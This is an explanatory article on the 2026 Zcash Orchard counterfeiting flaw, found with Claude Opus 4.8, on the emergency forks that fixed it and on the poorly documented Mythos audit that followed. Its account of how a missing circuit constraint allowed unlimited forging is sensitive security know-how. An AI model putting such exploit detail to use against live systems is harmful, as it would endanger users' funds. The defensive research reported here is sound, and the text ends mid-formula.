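# The Mythos security audit of Zcash, June 2026

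## How Zcash hides payments, and who checks its code

Zcash is a cryptocurrency, launched in 2016, whose users can pay one another without showing the public who paid whom or how much. On 12 June 2026 Zooko Wilcox, one of its founders, posted that the AI company Anthropic had audited Zcash with Mythos, its most capable line of models for security work, and had found no further serious bugs in the protocol. The post appears in Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs* (2026). It was news because two weeks earlier Taylor Hornby, a security researcher working with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, had found a four-year-old flaw that could have let an attacker forge Zcash's coins without anyone being able to tell.

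### Transparent and shielded payments

Zcash's rules cap the supply of its coin, ZEC, at 21 million. Zcash grew out of Bitcoin's software, and its users can still make transparent payments, as Bitcoin users do. A transparent payment records the sending address, the receiving address and the amount on the blockchain, a public ledger that computers called nodes keep and check, so anyone can add up the transparent coins. A shielded payment leaves only unreadable data on the ledger and a mathematical proof that the payer followed the rules.

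*Zerocash* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2014) introduced the scheme, and *Zcash Protocol Specification* (Hopwood, Bowe and colleagues, 2024) describes Zcash's version of it. Shielded value is held in notes, each a private record of an amount and the address that may spend it. When someone creates a note, the ledger receives only its commitment, a number computed from the note's contents and some random values. Nobody can work out the contents from the commitment, and the creator cannot later pass it off as a commitment to something else.

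Suppose Alice holds a note worth 5 ZEC and owes Bob 3. Leaving out the network fee, her wallet does four things:

1. It makes two new notes, one of 3 ZEC for Bob and one of 2 ZEC for Alice herself as change, and computes a commitment for each.
2. It computes the nullifier of the old note. This is a marker that only someone with the right secret key can compute, and each note has exactly one that is valid.
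3. It encrypts the details of each new note so that only the recipient can read them.
4. It produces a proof that all of this is in order, and sends the proof to the network with the nullifier, the two commitments and the encrypted details.

The nodes check the proof and look for the nullifier in their list of published nullifiers. If the proof is valid and the nullifier is not on the list, they accept the payment and add the nullifier to the list. Bob's wallet tries its key on each new encrypted message until one opens, and then has 3 ZEC to spend. An onlooker sees a nullifier but cannot match it to a commitment, so the note Alice spent might be almost any note ever created in the pool.

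Now Alice tries to spend the same 5 ZEC again to pay Carol. The old commitment is still on the ledger, because the nodes can't tell which one to remove, and she can still prove that it is there. But the note has the same nullifier as before, so the nodes find it in their list and reject the payment. This protection depends on the proof also showing that Alice computed the nullifier correctly. If she could get an invented nullifier accepted, she could spend the 5 ZEC as often as she liked.

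According to Hopwood and colleagues, the payer also proves that a commitment to the old note is on the ledger, that she knows the key that goes with it, and that she computed the new commitments correctly. The amounts have to balance too. In the 2014 design, the proof had to show that the new notes added up to the old one, here 3 + 2 = 5. In Zcash's later pools, the nodes check the balance separately by adding together commitments to the amounts, without seeing the amounts themselves. If Alice moves part of her money to a transparent address, that part becomes public and is included in the sum.

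### Proofs, circuits and soundness

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about it. In the simplest version of Ben-Sasson and colleagues' scheme, every coin has the same value. Each coin has a serial number *sn* (later called a "nullifier"), a random secret *r*, and a commitment COMM(*r*, *sn*). The spender publishes *sn* and proves that they know an *r* for which COMM(*r*, *sn*) is on the list of commitments. The proof doesn't reveal *r*, so observers can't tell which coin is being spent. Zcash uses short proofs that require no exchange of messages between payer and checker. In the 2014 implementation, a transaction took up less than a kilobyte, and a node could verify it in under 6 milliseconds.

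Before a computer can prove a statement like this, someone has to turn it into a circuit, which is a set of equations called constraints. The payer's wallet fills in the secret numbers, and the proof shows that the payer knows numbers that satisfy every equation. The proof doesn't show whether the equations capture what the designers meant.

A toy example has nothing to do with Zcash's own code. Dana wants to prove what remainder is left when one divides 17 by 5. She announces a remainder *r*, keeps the quotient *q* to herself, and may use only whole numbers. The circuit has one constraint:

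17 = 5 × *q* + *r*

The honest answer is *q* = 3 and *r* = 2. But *q* = 2 and *r* = 7 also satisfy the equation, because 10 + 7 = 17, and so Dana can "prove" that the remainder is 7. Everyone knows that a remainder on division by 5 must be less than 5, and whoever wrote the circuit forgot to put that in. A second constraint repairs it:

*r* × (*r* − 1) × (*r* − 2) × (*r* − 3) × (*r* − 4) = 0

The product is zero only if *r* is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. For *r* = 7 it is 2,520, so the false claim fails.

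The circuit with one equation is under-constrained, meaning that it lacks an equation it needs, so false values can pass. Such bugs are hard to notice because the equation that is there is correct, and honest software always fills in 3 and 2, which pass with or without the second equation. Tests that run only honest payments therefore miss the bug. To find it, a reviewer has to check, for every value in a large circuit, whether a dishonest user could fill in a false one.

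Soundness is the property that no one can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. Dana's first circuit is not sound. The fault can also be in the proof system, the general method of proof on which a circuit runs, and Zcash has had both kinds. Hornby's guide for ZecSec, *Zcash Ecosystem Security*, records a mistake in the research paper behind Zcash's first proof system that would have allowed forgery. The 2026 flaw was in a circuit. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) traces it to an under-constrained element that let false inputs through a multiplication check.

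Soundness and privacy can fail separately. The 2026 flaw exposed nobody's payments, but the privacy that kept working would also have hidden a forger. If someone forged transparent coins, the public total would be wrong and anyone could see it. In a shielded pool the amounts are hidden, so the proof is the network's only evidence that a note's value is real. Once a false proof has passed, the forged note has a commitment like any other and, when its owner spends it, a nullifier like any other. The recipient cannot tell that it is forged, and neither can the developers, even after they fix the flaw, because fixing the circuit does not mark the false notes created earlier.

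In late July 2026, Galaxy Research, part of the cryptocurrency firm Galaxy Digital, put the contents of the affected pool at about 3.66 million ZEC, worth roughly $1.7 billion. That is more than a sixth of all the ZEC that can ever exist. Amounts become public when ZEC moves between pools. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* explains that a rule called the turnstile then stops more ZEC from leaving a pool than publicly entered it.

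Zcash has had four shielded pools:

- Sprout, the original pool of 2016, has taken in no new value since an upgrade in 2020, and EconoTimes' *Zcash Developers Work on Response to Possible Cryptographic Risks* (2026) reports a proposal to disable it.
- Sapling followed in 2018 with much faster shielded payments, and it is still in use.
- Orchard opened in May 2022, became the main shielded pool, and is the one in which Hornby found the counterfeiting flaw.
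- Ironwood opened in July 2026 with the corrected Orchard circuit and, according to the Zcash Foundation's *Module ironwood*, its own separate set of nullifiers.

### Who does what

Several organisations write Zcash's software and argue over its rules, and community polls are only advisory. The Electric Coin Company, which Wilcox used to head, was the leading developer for years.

Shielded Labs, which requested the Mythos audit, is a Swiss non-profit association led by its executive director, Jason McGee. Wilcox joined in 2024 as head of product and took a seat on the board. Donations from holders and supporters of ZEC, including Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, fund the organisation. Donors who own ZEC have good reason to pay for a thorough search for bugs, but they have an equally strong interest in it finding none.

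Josh Swihart, former chief executive of the Electric Coin Company, founded Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), and the core developers joined it when they left that company. Its investors include Paradigm and a16z crypto, according to The Defiant's *Zcash Dev Team's New Company Raises $25M in Seed Round*. ZODL's engineers received Hornby's report of the flaw and coordinated the emergency fix.

The Zcash Foundation, a US non-profit, makes Zebra, a program for running a node. A correction to Zcash's rules protects people only once node software enforces it. Node software can also have serious bugs of its own that don't involve a circuit. According to ZecHub, a community wiki, one Zebra release early in 2026 fixed two critical flaws, one of which could have split the network into two incompatible ledgers.

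Project Tachyon is cryptographer Sean Bowe's effort to let Zcash handle far more payments. Its team worked with Shielded Labs, ZODL, the Foundation and Valar Group, another group of developers, on the design and review of Ironwood. The Tachyon Foundation commissioned an outside audit of the Orchard code in June 2026.

Hornby already knew Zcash well when Shielded Labs engaged him in April 2026 to look for flaws in the protocol. He had co-written the protocol specification with three others while at the Electric Coin Company, and under the name ZecSec he had spent more than a year auditing Zcash wallets and related software. That experience matters in judging how much of the discovery to credit to the AI model.

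### What an audit report contains

Outside firms have audited Zcash's code since 2016. A security audit normally ends in a written report, and readers first need to know which parts of the system the reviewers examined, for whom, and how much time they had. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026), which the Tachyon Foundation paid for, states that two consultants worked for one week and lists the areas of code they covered.

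The report also identifies the exact version of the code reviewed. For example, zkSecurity examined release 0.14.0 of the Orchard software. NCC Group (2023), which audited Zebra for the Zcash Foundation, linked to fixed snapshots of the components and to the edition of the specification it used. Programmers change code often, and a result for one version does not carry over to the next. Without a version, nobody can later tell whether the reviewers missed a bug or programmers introduced it after the review.

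Audits also differ in method. Reviewers may read the code line by line, compare it with the specification, run automatic tools over it or test it with hostile inputs, and each method catches some faults better than others. When an AI model is used, the method also includes its instructions, how many times it ran over the same code, and who separated its real findings from its false alarms.

Auditors grade each finding by severity, which usually combines the damage a flaw could do with how easily an attacker could use it. One NCC Group finding concerned traces of a secret key left in a computer's memory, which an intruder might use to rebuild the key and forge signatures. Another concerned a fragile step in how dummy notes are created during mining. Neither is a counterfeiting flaw. Minor findings are still useful to an outsider because they show where the reviewers looked closely. A report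 of no serious flaws is easier to believe when it also lists minor ones in the same code.

An audit report ends by stating what the reviewers left out, what they took on trust, and that they may have missed something. zkSecurity heads its public list of reports "Best-effort security assessments". In *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?*, ZODL's developers explain how the flaw got past Orchard's experienced designers and reviewers, and concede that a review can show only that nobody spotted a problem. Reviewers often run short of time. In his guide for auditors, Hornby complained that engineers new to Zcash spent a large part of an audit just finding the code that implements the network's rules.

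## The counterfeiting flaw found with Claude Opus 4.8

### Why Shielded Labs hired Hornby

In April 2026, Shielded Labs hired Taylor Hornby part-time for three months because, it said in a forum post, people were reporting bugs in Zcash's software faster than before. In March, an outside researcher had used AI to find a critical flaw in zcashd, the older of Zcash's two node programs, that others had missed for nearly six years. That researcher and three others then found more flaws in zcashd and in Zebra. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* covers one batch from that spring, which Alex Sol reported to Shielded Labs on 4 April. The batch included a bug in the accounting behind the turnstile, which limits withdrawals from a pool. ZODL's engineers patched it.

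Shielded Labs also wanted the several teams searching for bugs to reach the point where none of them found any. It reasoned that an attacker with off-the-shelf AI tools would then be unlikely to find any either. That holds only while attackers have no better tools than the defenders had when they last searched, and a new model can suddenly change that.

ZODL later described Hornby as an independent researcher. He did not work for any of the teams that write the code, though he sat on the board of the Zcash Foundation, which develops Zebra.

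### The find on 29 May

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on Thursday 28 May. According to Wilcox and colleagues, Hornby used it for a narrowly targeted review of the Orchard circuit, with software and instructions he had built himself, and found the flaw the next day.

Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026), a repost of a CryptoPotato article, relays a fuller account from Hornby. He had the model search the Orchard circuit and halo2, the software library that Orchard's proofs run on, for soundness and privacy failures. At about 6 p.m. on 29 May, one of his AI agents flagged a problem that might let someone spend an Orchard note twice.

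Many such alarms are false. Least Authority, a security firm that ran its own AI-assisted audit of Zcash that spring, reports in *AI Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* that it had to discard many duplicates and false positives. To check his alarm, Hornby wrote a test program with Claude's help and tried it on a similar circuit, then on the real one. He also ran a complete attack in regtest, a private network on his own computer that applies the same validation rules as the live one. Each round doubled the value of a note, and he continued until the test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC, nearly half of all the ZEC that can ever exist. Reaching that amount from a single coin takes 24 doublings. He sent none of these transactions to the live network or the public test network.

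This test is the strongest evidence in the case. Zcash's own validation rules accepted the forged coins, which shows the flaw was real without relying on the model's or Hornby's opinion.

The working attack took about six hours to develop, and Hornby said that the model needed little guidance beyond a few hints. The six-hour figure is consistent with the other recorded times, if they are all in the same time zone. Hornby reported the flaw to ZODL at 23:53 Mountain time on 29 May (05:53 UTC on 30 May).

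### The missing equation

The flaw is CVE-2026-54496 in the public catalogue of software flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in an open database of such flaws, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects that an attacker could seriously damage the system's integrity over the network, without special access or any action by a victim. The score includes no harm to confidentiality.

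Orchard's keys and addresses rely on an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding any two of its points to get another. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly even when the number is enormous, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. Each Orchard address has a base point and a second point, which the owner's wallet computes by multiplying the base point by a secret number called the incoming viewing key. The wallet also uses this key to recognise incoming payments.

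When Alice spends a note, the circuit is supposed to check that her viewing key, multiplied by the base point of the note's address, gives the address's second point. The fuller advisory, OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), explains that forcing Alice to use the right viewing key also forces her to publish the right nullifier, because the viewing key comes in part from the secret key that determines the nullifier.

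The circuit carries out the multiplication in a long series of small steps, each using the base point. One equation required the base point to stay the same from step to step, but no equation in that part of the circuit required it to be the base point of Alice's address.

An example with ordinary numbers shows why that matters. Suppose the base is 7 and the second number is 42. Only the key 6 should pass, because 6 × 7 = 42. If a dishonest payer can replace the 7 with 14, the key 3 also passes, because 3 × 14 = 42.

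In Orchard, a false base point let a payer pass the check with a key that did not belong to the note. The wrong key produced a wrong nullifier, so the payer could spend the same note again. Honest wallets always used the true base point, and their payments went through normally for four years.

The repair adds the missing equation, which makes the base point in the first step equal to the address's base point. The existing equation then keeps that value the same through the remaining steps. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026), a security firm's blog post, describes the fix as two lines of code. The corrected circuit first appeared in version 0.14.0 of the Orchard software, the version that zkSecurity later audited.

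The July advisory adds that an attacker could also have stolen other people's notes, a danger that neither ZODL's announcement nor the disclosure of 4 June mentions. The attacker would have needed to know a note's private contents, for example by obtaining the owner's viewing key. Some users keep their spending keys on a separate hardware device so that a hacked computer can't empty their wallet, and the flaw would have let an attacker get around that protection. The turnstile could not have revealed such a theft, because stealing a note does not change the total in the pool, but the victim could have noticed it when the note would no longer spend.

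An attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC inside Orchard, but the turnstile would have stopped anyone from withdrawing more than the pool's public balance. Wilcox and colleagues described the unlimited creation, while OSV lists the turnstile's limit, so their accounts of the risk can look contradictory. If the forger had withdrawn first, the remaining balance would have been too small to cover honest holders' funds.

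### How reliably AI found it

The security firm QuillAudits wrote on 12 June that Claude Opus 4.8 found the flaw only when directed at the multiplication component, and that it missed the flaw three times out of four in broader runs. *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), published by the security firm BlockSec on 10 June, said that older AI models had also missed the flaw in audits of the same circuit.

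Both statements are plausible, but for now neither can be traced to Hornby's own words. QuillAudits gives no source. BlockSec cites the 4 June disclosure, but that post doesn't mention an earlier failed AI run. The post does refer readers to a full report and a work log by Hornby, and both firms may have drawn on those.

QuillAudits' version also contradicts itself. If the model missed the flaw in three of four broader runs, it found it in the fourth, so it did not need to be directed to the right component. According to CryptoPotato, the first alarm came from a review of the whole halo2 library and the Orchard circuit, which sounds more like a broad run than a directed one. The accounts would be consistent if Hornby found the flaw in a broad run and then repeated the search in several ways to see how often the model would succeed, but this is a guess.

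Suppose that the figure is right and that there were four broader runs. One hit in four tells us little about the detection rate, the chance that a review finds a flaw that is there. By the usual 95% interval, the true rate for such a run could be anything from about 1% to 81%. If it was 25%, the chance that at least one of *n* separate runs finds the flaw is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

The chance of finding the flaw at least once is 25% with one run and 68% with four, and it takes eleven runs to pass 95%. A single broad run that reported nothing would therefore have been poor evidence that the circuit was sound. These figures apply only to this flaw. The same model may miss other flaws every time, and repeating the search would not find those.

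The timing of Hornby's discovery gives some independent support to BlockSec's claim about older models. He began using AI tools on Zcash as soon as Shielded Labs engaged him in April, and found the flaw one day after Opus 4.8 came out, which suggests that the new model made the difference. But Wilcox and colleagues do not say whether he had already used older models on the Orchard circuit, and he may not have reached it until then.

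Least Authority's audit is a better-documented comparison. Zcash Community Grants, which funds work on Zcash, commissioned it. Over seven weeks the firm built its tools, searched five bodies of code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and checked the results by hand. Both the halo2 library, which contained the flaw, and the Orchard software were in scope, and the firm paid particular attention to the soundness of the proof system. It sent its final reports on 29 May, the day of Hornby's discovery, with 47 confirmed issues:

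| Code | Confirmed issues | Most serious |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 17 | 5 high |
| zcashd | 10 | 1 medium |
| Orchard | 11 | 4 medium |
| halo2 | 2 | 1 high |
| librustzcash (shared library) | 7 | 4 medium |

Least Authority's summary does not identify the high-severity issue in halo2, but the issue is probably not the counterfeiting flaw. The firm had sent selected Zcash developers its most serious findings in interim reports, yet ZODL's engineers began work on the flaw only after they heard from Hornby, and ZODL credits him alone with finding it. So professional auditors using two strong models to look for soundness problems probably reviewed the faulty code and missed the flaw.

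Still, this doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Least Authority divided two to three weeks of searching among five codebases, whereas Hornby concentrated on one part of the system, and he had helped write the specification for it. The firm suggested limiting a future audit to the most critical components, and regretted that Opus 4.8 had come out only a day before it delivered its reports. To separate the model's contribution from Hornby's, someone would have to run an older model on the same circuit with his instructions. If BlockSec's claim refers to Hornby's earlier runs, it would come close to describing that test, which is another reason its missing source matters.

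BlockSec concludes that neither the expert nor the AI was enough alone. Specialists had worked on Orchard for four years without seeing the flaw, which is good evidence that expertise alone was not enough. The evidence that AI alone was not enough comes from runs with older models. None of the accounts describes a run of Opus 4.8 by someone without Hornby's knowledge of Zcash, so it is unknown whether an ordinary programmer or an attacker would have got the same result that weekend.

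### The emergency forks

ZODL engineers Daira-Emma Hopwood, Kris Nuttycombe and Jack Grigg confirmed the flaw within hours of Hornby's report. Hopwood called ZODL's chief executive, Josh Swihart, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 30 May. By then, according to HODLFM's *Zcash fixes critical Orchard bug*, the engineers had a fix.

Getting the network to adopt the fix was harder. Zcash's software is public, so a corrected circuit would have shown any careful reader where the flaw was while most nodes were still vulnerable. The engineers therefore split the repair in two, according to *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, ZODL's account of the response.

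They began with a soft fork, which tightens the network's rules. For about a day, nodes would reject every transaction that created or spent an Orchard note. This made the flaw unusable, and anyone who read the new code would learn only that something was wrong with Orchard.

NU6.2, a hard fork (a rule change that older software cannot follow), then introduced the corrected circuit. Nodes check proofs with a verifying key computed from the circuit, so the new circuit needed a new key. A node with only the old key would reject the new proofs. NU6.2 also kept the old key so that nodes could still verify Orchard payments made before the upgrade.

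Both forks needed the support of the miners, whose computers add new blocks of transactions to the ledger. ZODL began contacting miners and exchanges privately on the evening of Sunday 31 May, US time. It asked them to install urgent software that would freeze Zcash's main shielded pool, without telling the public why. Some wanted to check that the request was honest. According to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026), mining pools and exchanges asked for code reviews, and Swihart credited two mining pools, ViaBTC and Foundry, with a key part in coordinating the response.

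The times below come from ZODL's account, the public advisory and HODLFM's report. ZODL labels some times "EST", but the eastern United States was on daylight time in June, so the conversions assume ZODL meant local time.

| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 May, 05:53 | Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL's engineers |
| 30 May, 12:30 | ZODL acknowledges the report |
| 30 May, 14:00 | Hopwood calls Swihart |
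| Night of 31 May to 1 June | Private coordination with miners and exchanges begins |
| 1 June, about 23:30 | Miners and exchanges have the soft-fork software |
| 2 June, 02:00 | Planned start of the soft fork; the attempt fails |
| 2 June, about 03:30 to 04:00 | Soft fork takes effect at block 3,363,426 |
| 2 June, about 07:00 | The network is stable again |
| 3 June, 04:05 | NU6.2 hard fork at block 3,364,600 restores Orchard |
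| 4 June | Shielded Labs publishes its disclosure |

The first attempt failed, which ZODL blames on problems coordinating the deployment. Miners and exchanges had only about two and a half hours to install the software. The engineers quickly wrote a second patch and tied it to a block number. That fork worked, though the network was unstable for some hours while miners moved to the new rules. The flaw stayed open for about 70 hours after Hornby reported it, and Orchard was restored after 94 hours.

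The hard fork also left many wallets unable to send shielded ZEC until their makers, who had received little or no warning from ZODL, updated them. In the replies to ZODL's announcement, one user feared that their savings were gone, and others explained that they only had to wait. Another user pointed out that several websites for viewing the ledger, including one run by Foundry, still showed the old chain. The Zcash Foundation warned operators in *Zebra 5.0.0 (NU6.2)* (2026) that a node that had followed the wrong fork past the upgrade would have to download the ledger again or restore an earlier backup.

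Press reports give conflicting dates for the two forks, mainly because both happened late in the evening or around midnight in North America. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* dates the patch to 1 June, which is the date of the soft fork in US time. Wilcox and colleagues also date the fix to 1 June, and elsewhere in the same post say the response was complete on 2 June, which is also correct in Mountain time, where the hard fork came at 22:05 that day. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* puts the soft fork at 02:00 UTC on 2 June, but that was the planned time of the failed attempt. QuillAudits' claim that the soft fork came within 48 hours of ZODL's acknowledgement is wrong, since the gap was about 63 hours.

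The block numbers are consistent with the reported dates. The two forks are 1,174 blocks apart, or about 24 and a half hours at Zcash's target of one block every 75 seconds. Counting back from 04:05 UTC on 3 June puts the soft fork at roughly 03:40 UTC on 2 June, close to the advisory's 03:30.

### The disclosure of 4 June

ZODL made the first announcement once the hard fork was complete. It described the problem as a soundness flaw that could affect "the pool's accounting guarantees", and said that the total supply of ZEC was safe and that there was no evidence of an attack. ZODL also notified the maintainers of other systems that use Orchard's technology.

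On 4 June Wilcox and colleagues published a blunter post to add context. They wrote that anyone who knew of the flaw could have made unlimited counterfeit ZEC in Orchard without detection, and that cryptography alone could not establish whether anyone had. They thought this was unlikely to have happened, but told users not to rely on their judgement. ZODL's statement that it had found no evidence of an attack was true, but the post was more informative because an attack would have left no clear evidence. The price of ZEC fell sharply after the second post.

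One user replied by asking what would happen if a hostile group found the next bug first, using Mythos or whatever model was then the most capable. Shielded Labs was exploring a new shielded pool that would let anyone check the supply, and it was starting a project to prove mathematically that the Orchard circuit had no more undiscovered bugs. It was also looking for a head of security and a cryptographer. The next stage of the AI-assisted search for bugs had already begun, with help from Hornby and Anthropic.

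## The Mythos audit: what was announced and what was not

On Friday 12 June, eight days after the disclosure, Wilcox thanked Anthropic on X for helping to protect Zcash users and wrote, "At Shielded Labs's request, they ran a security audit of Zcash with Mythos." He reported that the audit "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol." He added that Shielded Labs and others were still working to harden Zcash, and told readers to stay tuned for updates. Bitcoinist printed the whole five-sentence post, and nearly everything else published about the audit is commentary on it.

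### What the post claimed

Wilcox said Anthropic ran the audit itself, but he did not say how much of the work its staff did. They may have studied Zcash's design, picked out the riskiest parts and checked each of the model's reports by hand, or they may have just run Mythos on the code and passed on its output. Bitcoinist cautioned against calling it a full audit led by people at Anthropic unless an official source confirmed that.

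Yellow's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws*, a story on a cryptocurrency news site, adds that Shielded Labs supplied the prompts. That would matter because Hornby had found the Orchard flaw with his own instructions, and Mythos may have worked from the same ones. But Yellow gives no source, and its story contains mistakes. It says that the soft fork reopened the Orchard pool, when the fork closed it, and that the network created no extra coins, which nobody could know. The claim about the prompts is still plausible, since Wilcox and colleagues had written on 4 June that both Hornby and Anthropic were helping with the next stage of the search.

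Shielded Labs asked for the audit, and a member of its board announced the result. Anthropic, which has no obvious stake in the price of ZEC, appears to have published nothing about it.

The phrase "any more serious bugs" can mean further serious bugs or bugs of greater severity. Wilcox almost certainly meant the former, since it is hard to think of a much worse bug than one that allows unlimited forgery. His claim would therefore still be true if Mythos had rediscovered bugs that people already knew about, and by 12 June there were many of those. Least Authority alone had confirmed 47 issues. On 29 May, the day of Hornby's find, the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 4.5.0 Release* announced a fix for a critical flaw in how Zebra counted signature checks. Zcash's release notes for zcashd 6.12.5, the version that carried the soft fork, list six flaws besides the Orchard one. One of these would have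 let a miner crash a node with a single block, and the node would have crashed again every time it restarted.

He did not define "serious" either, and the threshold makes a large difference. Least Authority graded 6 of its 47 issues high, 17 medium, and 24 low or informational. The firm found 6 serious issues if only high counts, and 23 if medium counts too. In the Orchard and halo2 code, including medium issues raises the count from one to five. Mythos could therefore have found several medium flaws in Zcash without contradicting the post.

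It is also unclear who rated the severity of the findings. Pogorelec (2026), in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, reports that 13 of 27 severity ratings on Mythos findings were too high. A model that tends to overrate its findings is less likely to rate a serious bug as minor, but 27 ratings are a small sample.

Strictly speaking, a protocol is the set of rules in the specification, and programs such as Zebra implement those rules. In the signature-counting flaw, the rule was sound but Zebra applied it wrongly. OSV's *CVE-2026-52735* (2026) explains that Zebra could accept a block that zcashd would reject, so the two programs could have ended up following different ledgers. If Wilcox used "protocol" in the strict sense, his claim does not cover flaws like this one.

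But the strict sense would also exclude Hornby's flaw, because the specification already required payers to prove that they held the right key and the circuit failed to enforce this. By writing "any more", Wilcox counted that flaw as a protocol bug, so he must regard the circuits as part of the protocol. It is unclear whether he also includes the halo2 library, the rest of the node software or the wallets.

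Headlines in Bitcoinist and Yellow left out some of Wilcox's qualifications. Bitcoinist's omitted "any more", so it reads as if Zcash had no serious protocol bugs at all, two weeks after an emergency over such a bug. Yellow's omitted "serious" and reported no new flaws of any kind. Yellow also used the heading "Mythos Clears The Zcash Protocol", which suggests that the model had examined the whole protocol. Further down, both stories correctly report that the audit found no new serious bugs. Yellow also says the team promised more detail on the findings, but Wilcox promised only "updates", straight after a sentence about security work in general.

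### What is missing

Bitcoinist listed the details that readers still needed: the exact version of the code, the range of changes examined, the configuration of the model and the issues reviewed. Neither Shielded Labs nor Anthropic appears to have published any of them since. The length of the audit, its cost and any lesser findings are also unknown. Least Authority's audit, which relied on AI models too and ended two weeks earlier, makes a useful comparison:

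| | Least Authority's audit | Mythos audit |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | Zcash Community Grants | Shielded Labs |
| Code examined | Five named codebases | "Zcash" |
| Models | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 | Mythos, version unknown |
| Duration | Seven weeks | Unknown |
| Search method | Three search strategies, with extra ones for some projects | Unknown |
| Checks on findings | Duplicate checks, tests and manual review | Unknown |
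| Result | 47 issues, graded by severity | No further serious bugs; lesser findings unknown |

Least Authority first had its AI agents search each whole codebase, asking them for one concrete lead at a time that nobody had already recorded. It then gave them a description of the likely threats to each project, and finally narrowed the search to particular attacks and selected parts of the code. Outsiders can see that this search was broad and fairly short, and give its results less weight accordingly. They can't assess the Mythos audit in this way, and it may have been much more or much less thorough than Least Authority's.

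There can be good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since a list of them would help attackers even if each flaw were minor. This reason doesn't apply to the dates of the audit, the version of the code or the number of runs, and it weakens over time.

Anthropic also publishes hashes of documents about findings it cannot yet describe. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text without revealing its contents. Once the text is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the wording has not changed. Anthropic or Shielded Labs could have published the hash of an audit report on 12 June and released the report later.

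The next stage of the search was already under way by the disclosure of 4 June. If that stage was the Mythos audit, the audit started by 4 June and probably after Hornby's find on 29 May, which is 8 to 14 days before the announcement. Mythos itself may have run for only a few hours of that time.

Zcash's code changed during this time. The corrected Orchard circuit went live on 3 June, and Zebra went from version 4.5.0 on 29 May to the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 5.1.1* (2026) on 11 June, the day before Wilcox's post. That last release changed only how long a copy of Zebra runs before it has to be replaced, but the earlier changes were substantial.

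Which version Mythos audited matters most for the circuit. If Anthropic gave it the old circuit, the model had a chance to find Hornby's flaw independently. Finding it would have been direct evidence that Mythos can detect this sort of bug, while missing it would have been a warning that it may not. If Anthropic used only the corrected circuit, it did not run that test. Someone with access to Mythos could still run it on the old code, although descriptions of the flaw are now public and a newer model may have been trained on them.

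### Mythos in June 2026

From April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted partners. Under Project Glasswing, it gave early access mainly to large software makers so they could fix their products before attackers had anything similar. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic said it had first briefed senior US officials on what Mythos could do in attack and defence.

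On 9 June Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Yellow calls Fable 5 the first Mythos model open to the public, and reports that it routed cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A member of the public who asked Fable 5 to audit Zcash would therefore have got an answer from Opus 4.8, the model Hornby had already used.

On 12 June, the day of Wilcox's post, Anthropic switched off both models for all users to comply with a US export control order that it disputed. Yellow reports both the order and the audit but does not suggest that the order cut the audit short. While the order was in force, no outside user could have repeated the audit with Mythos 5, even with the full instructions. Access had returned by 24 August, when *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) described Anthropic extending Mythos 5 to corporate security teams, with safeguards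 and a requirement that people review the results.

Wilcox wrote only "Mythos", so it isn't known whether Anthropic used Mythos 5. If the audit began by 4 June, it began before Mythos 5 came out, which suggests that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, the version partners had been using since April. But Anthropic can run its own models before releasing them, and it may have switched models partway through the audit.

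By June, Anthropic had said that Mythos had flagged more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, according to Yellow. On 24 June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* that testers had used Mythos to find flaws in secret government systems. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible vulnerabilities found by Mythos and its other Claude models since the previous November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

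Anthropic's 94.2% is the share of reported flaws that were real, not the chance that Mythos finds a flaw. If a program has 100 flaws and a model reports ten, all of them real, it has still missed 90% of the flaws. The detection rate depends on the flaws that the model did not report, and nobody has counted those. Measuring it would require testing the model on unfamiliar code with known flaws.

Anthropic's public list has about 95 entries in the CVE catalogue, none for a Zcash project. About two-thirds are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, or keeps using memory it has already released. Such an error often crashes the program, so a model can check for one by running the code and watching for a crash. A missing equation in a circuit doesn't cause a crash, so a model can't detect it this way.

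A few entries are closer to Zcash's problem. In wolfSSL, a library that programs use to encrypt connections, Claude models found flaws that let anyone forge certain digital signatures and certificates. Like the Orchard circuit, the library accepted something false. Anthropic does not say whether Mythos or another of its models found each flaw.

### How much a clean result is worth

Let *p* be the chance, before a review, that the code contains a serious flaw, and let *d* be the detection rate. Assume that the reviewers never report a serious flaw that isn't there. After a clean result, the chance that there is a flaw anyway is

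P(flaw | clean) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

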